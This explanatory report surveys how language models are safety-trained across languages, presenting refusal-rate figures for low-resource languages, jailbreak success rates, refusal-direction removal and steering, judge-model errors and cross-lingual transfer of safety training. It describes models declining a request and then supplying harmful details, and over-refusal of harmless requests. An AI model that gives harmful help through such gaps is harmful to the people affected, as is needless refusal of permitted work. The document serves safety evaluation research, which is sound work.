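# Safety training across languages and the English-like internal representations of language models

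## How does one model learn many languages, and how is it taught to refuse?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model that has been further trained to answer people. The companies that build chatbots also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon. People write to chatbots in many languages, but most of the training text is in English, and so is most of the refusal training. Researchers have found that many models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training text. Other researchers have looked inside such models and found signs that they process the meaning of a sentence in much the same way whatever its language, and in a way that leans towards English. How these two findings fit together bears on whether a model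 has one set of values or a somewhat different set for each language.

### Learning from uneven text

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they train the model on an enormous collection of text, gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). The model uses the same numbers for every language in the collection, rather than a separate set for each. How well it handles a language depends a good deal on how much text in that language the collection contains.

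Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, is the standard example because Meta published the mix of languages in its training data. According to the technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), English accounts for 89.70% of the documents. Another 8.38% is text whose language the detection software could not identify, some of it program code. German is the next largest at 0.17%, while French makes up 0.16% and Chinese 0.13%. Meta lists only languages that make up at least 0.005%, and Arabic and Hindi are not among them.

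A sliver of a very large collection can still be a lot of text. Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens, so 0.13% comes to about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, as Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues calculate in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). (The figure is rough, since Meta counted documents and not tokens.)

Skills also carry over from one language to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, gave several models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Google's Gemma 3 solved 96.0% of them in English and 84.4% in Swahili. Llama 3.1, a smaller model from Meta, solved 78.8% in English and 54.8% in Swahili. Swahili web text is scarce, so Gemma probably didn't learn its mathematics from it. These results don't show whether refusal carries over as well as arithmetic does.

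Llama 2 is more than three years old, which is very old for a language model. It remains the usual example partly because developers seldom publish figures on the languages in their training text. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases and found only two that described this language mix fully enough to meet their criterion. Llama 2 met it, but Llama 3.1 did not.

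Without figures for the mix of languages in each model's training text, Takase and Honda estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 stretches of text from an empty prompt and counting the languages that came out. They estimate that English makes up 92.3% of the training text of Llama 3.1 and 74.9% of Gemma 3's. For Qwen 3, a Chinese model, the estimate is 73.4% English and 22.8% Chinese. English makes up 43.0% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The method puts languages in roughly the right order, but its exact percentages are less reliable. For the two Llama 2 models that Takase and Honda checked against Meta's figures, the rank correlation was 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement.

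The absolute amount of non-English training data has grown since Llama 2, though English still dominates. *UberWeb* (2026) puts the multilingual part of Llama 3.2's training data at 8% of nine trillion tokens, or about 100 billion tokens for each of seven languages. That is nearly forty times the amount of Chinese in Llama 2's training data.

### Inside the model

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and for each of them it stores a vector, which is just a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in the smallest version, 8,192 in the largest. A request enters the model as a row of these vectors, one per token. The row then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version and 80 in the largest. Each layer works out a correction to every vector, using that vector and the ones before it, and adds the correction on:

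$$v_{j,i} = v_{j-1,i} + C_j(v_{j-1,1}, \dots, v_{j-1,i})$$

Here $v_{j,i}$ is the vector of the *i*-th token after layer *j*, and $C_j$ is the calculation that produces layer *j*'s correction. This running vector, which each layer updates rather than replaces, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

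The vector is the same size at every layer, which makes the model easier to study. Researchers can read the vector at any layer, copy it from one run of the model into another, or alter it and see what the model then writes. In one common method, the logit lens, they treat a middle layer's vector as if it were the last layer's and see which word it would produce.

The numbers in these vectors aren't labeled by language. A Chinese sentence and its English translation enter the model as different tokens with different vectors, and experiments are needed to find out whether those vectors become similar in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues call it an open problem to tell whether such a vector corresponds to English, Chinese or no language at all.

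### Teaching refusal

Pretraining teaches a model to continue both scam emails and recipes. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Llama 2 shows the two usual methods.

The simpler method trains the model on example answers. Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 requests, each paired with the answer the model should give, and most pairs were meant to teach helpfulness or safety. In one pair, the user asks to be roasted brutally, with swearing, and the answer declines and offers constructive feedback instead. The model trains on these pairs much as it trained on web text, except that it learns only from predicting the answers, not the requests.

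After a few thousand safety examples Meta switched to preference comparisons. An annotator writes a request that might draw out something harmful, compares several answers from the model, and picks the safest. From many such choices Meta trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. Its training pushes down the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

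where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers score the same, the quantity is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 3 points it falls to 0.05, and if the chosen answer trails by 3 points it rises to 3.05. The reward model thus comes to rank answers roughly as the annotators did. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Meta gives a before-and-after case. In response to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote one, complete with a robbery and unhelpful local police. The final version declined and explained why.

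Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Meta collected 210 harmless requests that look suspicious, including one for the recipe of a sweet called Christmas Crack, and the model wrongly refused more of them as the share of safety data grew. A refusal rate therefore means little unless researchers count harmful and harmless requests separately, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

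Most of this work was in English. *Llama 2* acknowledges this and warns that the model's performance in other languages remains fragile. Other languages did enter the safety work in one odd way, as Meta's list of ways a user might coax out a bad answer includes writing in a language other than English, along with misspelling and role play.

The imbalance has largely practical causes. Developers designed most safety methods for English, and the methods need large annotated datasets that most languages do not have, as Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues point out in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The data for testing safety is also mostly in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 78.5% of the safety datasets were in English only, and adds that English safety data reflects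 Western cultural norms. So a model that refuses a harmful request in Yoruba or Tajik is probably relying mostly on transfer.

### Which languages are low-resource?

Researchers commonly use two measures of how well-resourced a language is. One is its share of Common Crawl, a web archive. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) count a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. They class German, Russian and Japanese as high-resource, Arabic, Korean and Hindi as medium-resource, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba as low-resource. They use Common Crawl as a proxy because developers rarely reveal what a particular model was trained on.

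This share is a crude stand-in because it counts only the main language of each web page, and the software Common Crawl uses to detect that language can recognise only 160 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Lists also differ in how they group languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Bengali in the medium group by its Common Crawl share, but in the low group when it follows the list of MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests in nine languages.

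The other yardstick is based on more than web pages. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts almost 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data they have. It measures unlabelled data, which is plain text, by Wikipedia pages. It measures labelled data, which is text or speech that people have annotated for some task, by counting datasets in two large catalogues.

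| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The two measures mostly agree, but Indonesian is an exception. It is only in class 3 because it has too little labelled data, yet it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and so counts as high-resource by that measure.

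Neither measure tracks the number of speakers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) compares speaker numbers with resource classes. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3. Polish also has fewer speakers than Yoruba but is two classes higher. Tajik, with 8.4 million speakers, is in class 1, and the Tajik National Corpus holds about 58 million words, a tiny amount compared with the 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese in Llama 2's training data. A weakness in a low-resource language can therefore affect many people. Ivanova also objects, with some justification, that researchers use the term "low-resource" inconsistently. She herself counts Belarusian as low-resourced, despite its class, because it has so little annotated data.

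### What a direction is

Much of the research on refusal inside models refers to directions in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer could hold. In a simplified model whose vectors have only two numbers, every request would be a point on a sheet of graph paper.

Suppose that harmful requests average out at the point (4, 5) and harmless ones at (1, 1). The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one runs 3 units to the right and 4 up, so its length is 5. Dividing the arrow by its length gives the direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A point's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, and a new request at (2, 3) falls between them at 3.6.

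Researchers can also move the point. Adding three lengths of the arrow takes the request from (2, 3) to (3.8, 5.4), where it scores 6.6, slightly above the typical harmful request. Subtracting 3.6 lengths takes it to (−0.16, 0.12), where it scores zero. Neither operation changes what the point encodes at right angles to the arrow, so in principle they change only the harmfulness signal that the rest of the model receives.

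In a real model the arrow has thousands of coordinates, and researchers compute it from the averages of many harmful and harmless requests. Most call it the refusal direction, though some call it the harmfulness direction. A request's position along it is its harmfulness score. An arrow computed from English requests might point in a different direction from one computed from Yoruba requests, so researchers have to measure whether the two align.

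### What would a value core be?

A value core is a single set of values, held in one internal form, that guides a model's conduct in every language. Refusal is the part of conduct that researchers can count most easily, but values take in more than that, such as what a model treats as fair or which risks it advises people to accept. The claim that a model has a value core breaks up into four tests:

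1. The model behaves the same way in every language.
2. It represents the relevant values internally in a form common to all languages.
3. That common form actually drives what the model does in each language.
4. The content of the values is not an inheritance from the culture of one language.

A model could pass some of these and fail others. A developer who trains refusal separately in fifty languages might get uniform behaviour produced by fifty unrelated mechanisms. A model might also represent harmfulness identically in every language and still answer harmful requests in some of them.

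A shared representation might also have no effect on the model's answer, even if researchers can detect it. To test for this, Aziz and colleagues first use the harmfulness score to check whether harmful and harmless requests are distinguishable inside the model, and then add or remove the direction to see whether refusals change.

Cultural origin is probably the hardest of the four to test. In the English part of Llama 2's training text, the word "American" appears in 69.4% of the documents that mention a nationality, and "Christian" is the most frequent religious term. Wendler and colleagues suggest that a model that routes its processing through English might also pick up Anglocentric patterns, from metaphors to emotional stance. Testing is also difficult because what deserves a refusal varies with culture and law, as Ivanova notes. A model with exactly the same refusals in every language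 might be applying one country's rules to everybody.

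## How much less often do models refuse harmful requests outside English?

Researchers have known since 2023 that even leading chatbots refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. The size of the gap depends on the model, the language and, more than it should, how researchers count refusals.

### Three open models in 23 languages

The most detailed recent figures come from Aziz and colleagues. They tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, three models from 2024 that anyone can download and run. All three are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model received the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, for about 74,000 answers in all. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

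On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The refusal rate fell by 9 percentage points between the high and medium groups and by 35 between the medium and low groups. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

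| Language | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| High-resource average | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 / 13.5 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
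| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of language. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, slightly more than the 85.3% Qwen refused in Dutch. A language's share of the web is also an imperfect predictor of refusal rates. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, compared with 76.6% in Hebrew.

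The harmless requests also help rule out the possibility that the models simply break down in languages like Khmer and refuse at random, since they would then refuse harmful and harmless requests about equally often. Aziz and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones and call the difference selectivity. It averages about 87 points in the high-resource languages and 34 in the low-resource ones, where the models refused 9.8% of harmless requests. So in low-resource languages the models still treat the two kinds of request differently, though much less so, and still answer most harmless ones. Refusal rates can't show whether the models fail to represent the harm or represent it and answer anyway.

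Some individual results look like a breakdown. In Amharic, Qwen refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests, its highest rate in any low-resource language, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. Yoruba is an outlier on harmless requests. Excluding it lowers their average refusal rate from just under 10% to 6.5%, while the average for harmful requests stays at 43.9%.

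### The safety institutes' joint test

A joint test by nine government bodies, made up of AI safety institutes (which test AI models) and similar offices, found a much smaller gap. Singapore led the test, which ran in the months before February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. For the nine other languages, they prepared over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules).

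The main score was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that human annotators judged both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report does not identify which model got which score. The rate for every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English rate.

This gap is so much smaller partly because an answer can be acceptable without being a refusal. Japan's institute published a breakdown of 400 Japanese answers from each model. For one model, annotators counted 152 refusals (38%), 167 acceptable answers that were not refusals, and 81 unacceptable answers, so 80% of its answers were acceptable. The other model refused 56% of the prompts, and 92.5% of its answers were acceptable. Some of the prompts were benign, so a perfect model would not have refused every prompt.

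The institutes also chose mostly better-resourced languages. Of the seven that Aziz and colleagues also tested, only Swahili is low-resource. The smaller Gemma 2 model in their study had a refusal rate for harmful requests 12 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English. This is in line with the joint test, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures.

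Averages across topics can also hide large differences. In French, both models' average acceptability was within about 1% of their English average, but they did 6 to 8 points better in French on requests for private information and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. On privacy, both models were less safe in English than in their best other language, with acceptability about 8% lower for one model and about 14% lower for the other.

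Models did worst overall on jailbreaking, where around 50% of responses were acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In the Japanese institute's run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Jailbreak prompts test whether a model still follows its rules when a prompt is designed to make it break them. This is harder than recognising a plainly harmful request, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

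### Commercial models

The open models in these tests are far weaker than the best commercial ones, so their 44% refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages may not apply to the newest Claude or Gemini. There is little direct evidence about commercial models in such languages. Some of it comes from *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in four West African languages, which was used in January 2026 to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model now well behind the company's best. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has around 2 million speakers.

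The benchmark has only 14 requests per language, so one answer changes a refusal rate by 7 percentage points. A refusal rate of 36% (5 of 14) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 61%. The sample is therefore too small to rank the four languages reliably, but the drop from English to Igala is too large to be due to chance.

However, the gap might come from how the requests were worded. Faruna's English requests were blunt, while many in the other languages presented the same intent as role play, history or folklore. Faruna reports that such framing raised compliance in English too, but judges language to be the bigger factor. The published rates don't separate the effects of framing and language. The scoring may also have widened the gap, because the software looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and could count a refusal written entirely in Yoruba as compliance. It also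 counted very short answers as refusals, which would have the opposite effect. The results are reasonable evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful requests less often in these languages than in English, but they are a poor measure of how much less often.

Developers publish test results for frontier models, the most capable of the day, in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results for clearly harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure.

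Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, the share of answers to harmful requests that did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1's rate was 94.67% through the API (the interface for software developers) without a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and 99.53% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, which adds such instructions. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% of them on Claude.ai.

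These rates pool all seven languages, so they could hide a lower rate in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts and six scored 100%, the seventh could have scored as low as 63% through the API, but no lower than about 97% on Claude.ai. So if the prompts were spread evenly, Claude.ai had no large gap among these seven languages in September, but the API could have had one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released in June, covers the same seven languages and again pools the results. The harmless response rate was 96.65% through the API and 99.20% on Claude.ai. The card also notes that output quality varies by language. It includes capability results on GMMLU, a general-knowledge exam whose full version covers Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba, so test material in low-resource languages evidently exists, at least for capability.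 Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest version, since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

A harmless response rate counts safe redirections as successes, so it is closer to the joint test's acceptability than to a refusal rate. It can also be stricter than a count of refusals, because a model can decline a request and still give harmful information. Much of Fable 5.1's shortfall through the API came from conversations about illegal drugs in which the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Annotators in the joint test saw similar responses, with a warning followed by the harmful content, in languages including English, French, Malay and Swahili.

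### Translations and automatic judges

Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to translate their English requests into the other languages, so models may refuse less often in low-resource languages partly because the translations are bad. To check, they used software to translate the requests back into English and score how close each was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 100. Average scores for harmful requests ranged from 88 (Khmer) to 94 (Sinhala) in the low-resource languages, and from 93 to 96 in the high-resource languages.

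Khmer has the lowest translation score of the six languages but the highest refusal rate, averaging 50% across the three models. Amharic, with a translation score of 92, averages 29%. This is some evidence that bad translation isn't driving the result, but it is weak, because a stilted or oddly formal sentence that real users wouldn't write can still keep its meaning when translated back into English.

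The institutes had native speakers check their translations but still had problems with them. The machine translations into Cantonese repeatedly lapsed into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from what people type to a chatbot. Names carried over from English or Japanese sometimes produced a mixture of languages, which may have affected the answers.

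The models did not always answer in the language of the prompt. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and Japan's institute found that 62% of a model's answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. A model's score for Japanese may therefore partly reflect answers it gave in English.

Then there is the question of who decides what counts as a refusal. With tens of thousands of answers, researchers usually leave this to another language model, known as an automatic judge. Aziz and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators on 600 answers in the six low-resource languages and found 92.5% agreement. This sounds better than it is, because most of the answers were not refusals, and two judges who mostly say "not a refusal" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

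$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.925 - 0.648}{1 - 0.648} \approx 0.79$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge labels a response a refusal. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.79 is good, but some labels may still be wrong.

The automatic judge also overcounted refusals. It counted 146 where the humans counted 127, and 32 of its 146 were wrong. The true refusal rate in low-resource languages is therefore probably somewhat below the reported 43.9%. The human check did not include high-resource languages, so it is unclear how much this changes the gap.

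In the joint test's Japanese results, the judge erred in the opposite direction, counting 67 refusals from one model where humans counted 152, and 150 from the other where humans counted 224. It also missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that came after the start of the answer, and Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. In Swahili, it counted more refusals than humans did. Researchers could correct for an error that was the same in every language, but one that varies by language can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

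Across all the joint test's labels, the judge model and the humans disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but in less than 5% of cases in four of the ten languages. The largest disagreements were as big as the gap between languages that the institutes were trying to measure, so the institutes based their headline figures on the human labels. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a follow-up exercise on agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, in which the institutes used two judge models instead of one.

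Human labels have problems too. Most languages in the joint test had few annotators, and Farsi had only one. Some annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In one case, the French and English annotators read similar answers but disagreed about whether the details were specific enough to be dangerous. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

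### Incoherent answers and local harms

Nonsense and harmful help both count as non-refusals, so a low refusal rate can overstate how often a model gives harmful help. In the joint test, annotators found incoherent replies in Telugu, Farsi and Swahili, including some that merely repeated the prompt. Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic, though its other answers would not necessarily help a criminal. But a model that learned better Amharic without learning to refuse harmful requests in it would become more dangerous.

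Acceptability has the reverse problem, as French annotators found answers that passed only because the model had misunderstood the instruction. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for awkward cases. Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for gibberish, off-topic replies and mixed languages.

Even a perfect translation of an English request tests only for harms that someone thought of in English. A small example is a prompt in the joint test about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which copying the poem is not an offence because its copyright expired in 2016.

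IndoSafety is a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited the requests, which include local topics such as religious and ethnic tensions and regional separatism. When Aziz and colleagues tested their three models on this set, Qwen refused 6.0% of the requests, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. These rates are far below the models' averages for translated requests in low-resource languages, even though Indonesian is high-resource by its share of the web.

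These figures probably overstate the danger. The set includes requests involving misleading information, privacy and over-reliance on chatbots, where a careful answer may be better than a refusal. It also has no English version to compare with. But the figures suggest that models can look much safer on translated English requests than on requests written with a particular country in mind.

Local knowledge also has limited influence if outsiders design the test. Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers in the joint test and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that the institute did not choose the models or define the measures, and that the records don't show that it had a right to repeat the evaluation.

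## Does safety training in one language carry over to others?

Developers would save a lot of work if a model that learned to refuse in English also refused in every other language it could read. In early work from 2024 and 2025, researchers found that preference training in English also improved models' behavior in other languages, and that reward models trained on English comparisons could help produce this improvement.

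*MPO* (2025) describes a method that measures how far a safe answer outscores a harmful one in English, then trains the model until the gap is about as large in other languages. The method beat existing ones on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The paper justifies using English as the standard on the grounds that safety guidelines are universal. This is more plausible for bomb-making than for subjects like blasphemy, where norms vary more between cultures.

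Other results are less encouraging. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) retested the published MPO version of Llama 3.1 on the MultiJail requests. Across nine languages other than English, the model gave harmful answers to 3.9% of the requests, compared with 3.3% for the model it was trained from. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Shen and colleagues had already found in 2024 that safety training mainly helped languages that were well represented in pretraining.

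### Twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained the same model on different sets of languages and compared the results to see how far English training carries over. They used RefusEU, a dataset they built in 12 European languages. A language model wrote harmful requests in each language, covering 14 kinds of crime and 10 styles such as slang and role play. Each request is paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

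Krasnodębska and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These versions gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests, respectively. The researchers then retrained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference comparisons, as Llama 2's training did, but needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began, and training raises the refusal's score relative to the harmful answer's.

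They used four training sets:

- all 12 languages (34,668 examples)
- the six they class as high-resource (17,334)
- English only (2,889)
- the 11 languages other than English (31,779)

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of 1,400 harmful test requests per language that drew a harmful answer. Lower is safer.

| Language | 8B: all 12 | 8B: six | 8B: English | 8B: no English | 70B: all 12 | 70B: six | 70B: English | 70B: no English |
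|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| German | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| French | 1.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spanish | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Portuguese | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Polish | 5.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
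| Czech | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Slovak | 9.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| Lithuanian | 6.9 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Latvian | 8.9 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. That is fair for the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the Slovenian requests. But English-only training cut that model's average rate of harmful answers from 69% to 9% in the six languages they class as low-resource (Polish and those below it in the table). They also write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their own figures this is true only of the larger model, and the smaller one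 did better with English alone.

These numbers have two limitations. The models had been through Meta's safety training before the refusal direction was removed, and reviving a lost behaviour may be easier than teaching a new one. The "low-resource" group includes Polish, which is in class 4 of 5 on Joshi and colleagues' scale, so the results may not hold for languages like Yoruba or Khmer.

### More languages or more data?

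The four training sets differ in size as well as language. The 12-language set has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so the larger model may have done better with it because of the extra languages or just because of the extra examples. Training on 34,668 English examples, or on 2,889 examples spread across the 12 languages, would help separate these explanations. Data quality also matters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

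Only the single-language runs, which Krasnodębska and colleagues carried out on the smaller model, hold the amount of data fixed. Averaged over all 12 test languages, the attack success rate was 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French, 5.8% after German, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. After training in Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests. English training worked better than Latvian training even on the Latvian requests (6.2% against 8.1%), and better than Lithuanian training on the Lithuanian requests.

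So safety training transfers much better from English to other languages than the reverse, at least in this model. The training data may be part of the reason. When a reviewer checked 100 examples per language, 93 of the "harmful" answers in English were actually dangerous, but only 63 in Latvian were, so the Latvian examples offered a weaker contrast. This can't fully explain the difference, because German had the lowest count, at 57, and German training transferred fairly well.

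Safety training may also have transferred so well in the smaller model partly because the model often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, it answered just 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak, down from 74%, and 45% of German requests in German, down from 88%. The larger model nearly always kept to the user's language, and after training it gave more harmful answers in Slovak and Slovenian than the smaller one did. An English refusal still counts as safe, though it is not much use to someone who can't read it.

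### Results that point both ways

Safety training can fail to transfer even between two well-resourced European languages. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) studied small versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, most of which were less safe in Italian than in English. They fine-tuned the models (trained the finished models further) on example answers, either in English alone or in both languages. The English-only training sometimes brought no improvement in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably solve the problem, and the bilingual training repeatedly did less well than other remedies. Changing the instructions in the prompt, which requires no training, was generally effective.

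This seems to conflict with RefusEU, where English-only training cut the smaller model's attack success rate in Italian from 64% to 3%. The experiments differ in at least two ways that could matter. Wu and Brandao's method trains the model only on good answers, while the DPO used in RefusEU trains it to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. RefusEU also started with models that had largely stopped refusing, which left far more room for improvement.

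Neuwinger and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale, with 44 training languages. They took 2,500 harmful English requests and replaced the phrases that made them harmful with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance". A model then translated the harmless-looking template and filled in the blanks in the new language. This avoids the refusals that well-trained models often give when asked to translate a harmful request. Filling the same blanks with innocent words gives a matching harmless request.

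They then tested the trained models in 60 languages, 16 of which were not in the training set. In Llama 3.1, the attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training languages other than English, and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the new ones, which included Hausa, Nepali, Welsh and Zulu. In Apertus, an open model, it fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the first group and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the second. This is good evidence that refusal carries over to languages the safety training left out, but it doesn't show that training in English alone would be enough, since the models had been trained to refuse in 44 languages.

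Some failures are also not visible in the averages. Apertus barely improved in Zulu, where its rate fell from 12.4% to 9.7%. In Olmo 3, another open model, the rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. The original rate may have been low because the model's Amharic was too poor to be much help to anyone, but we can't tell from the published rates.

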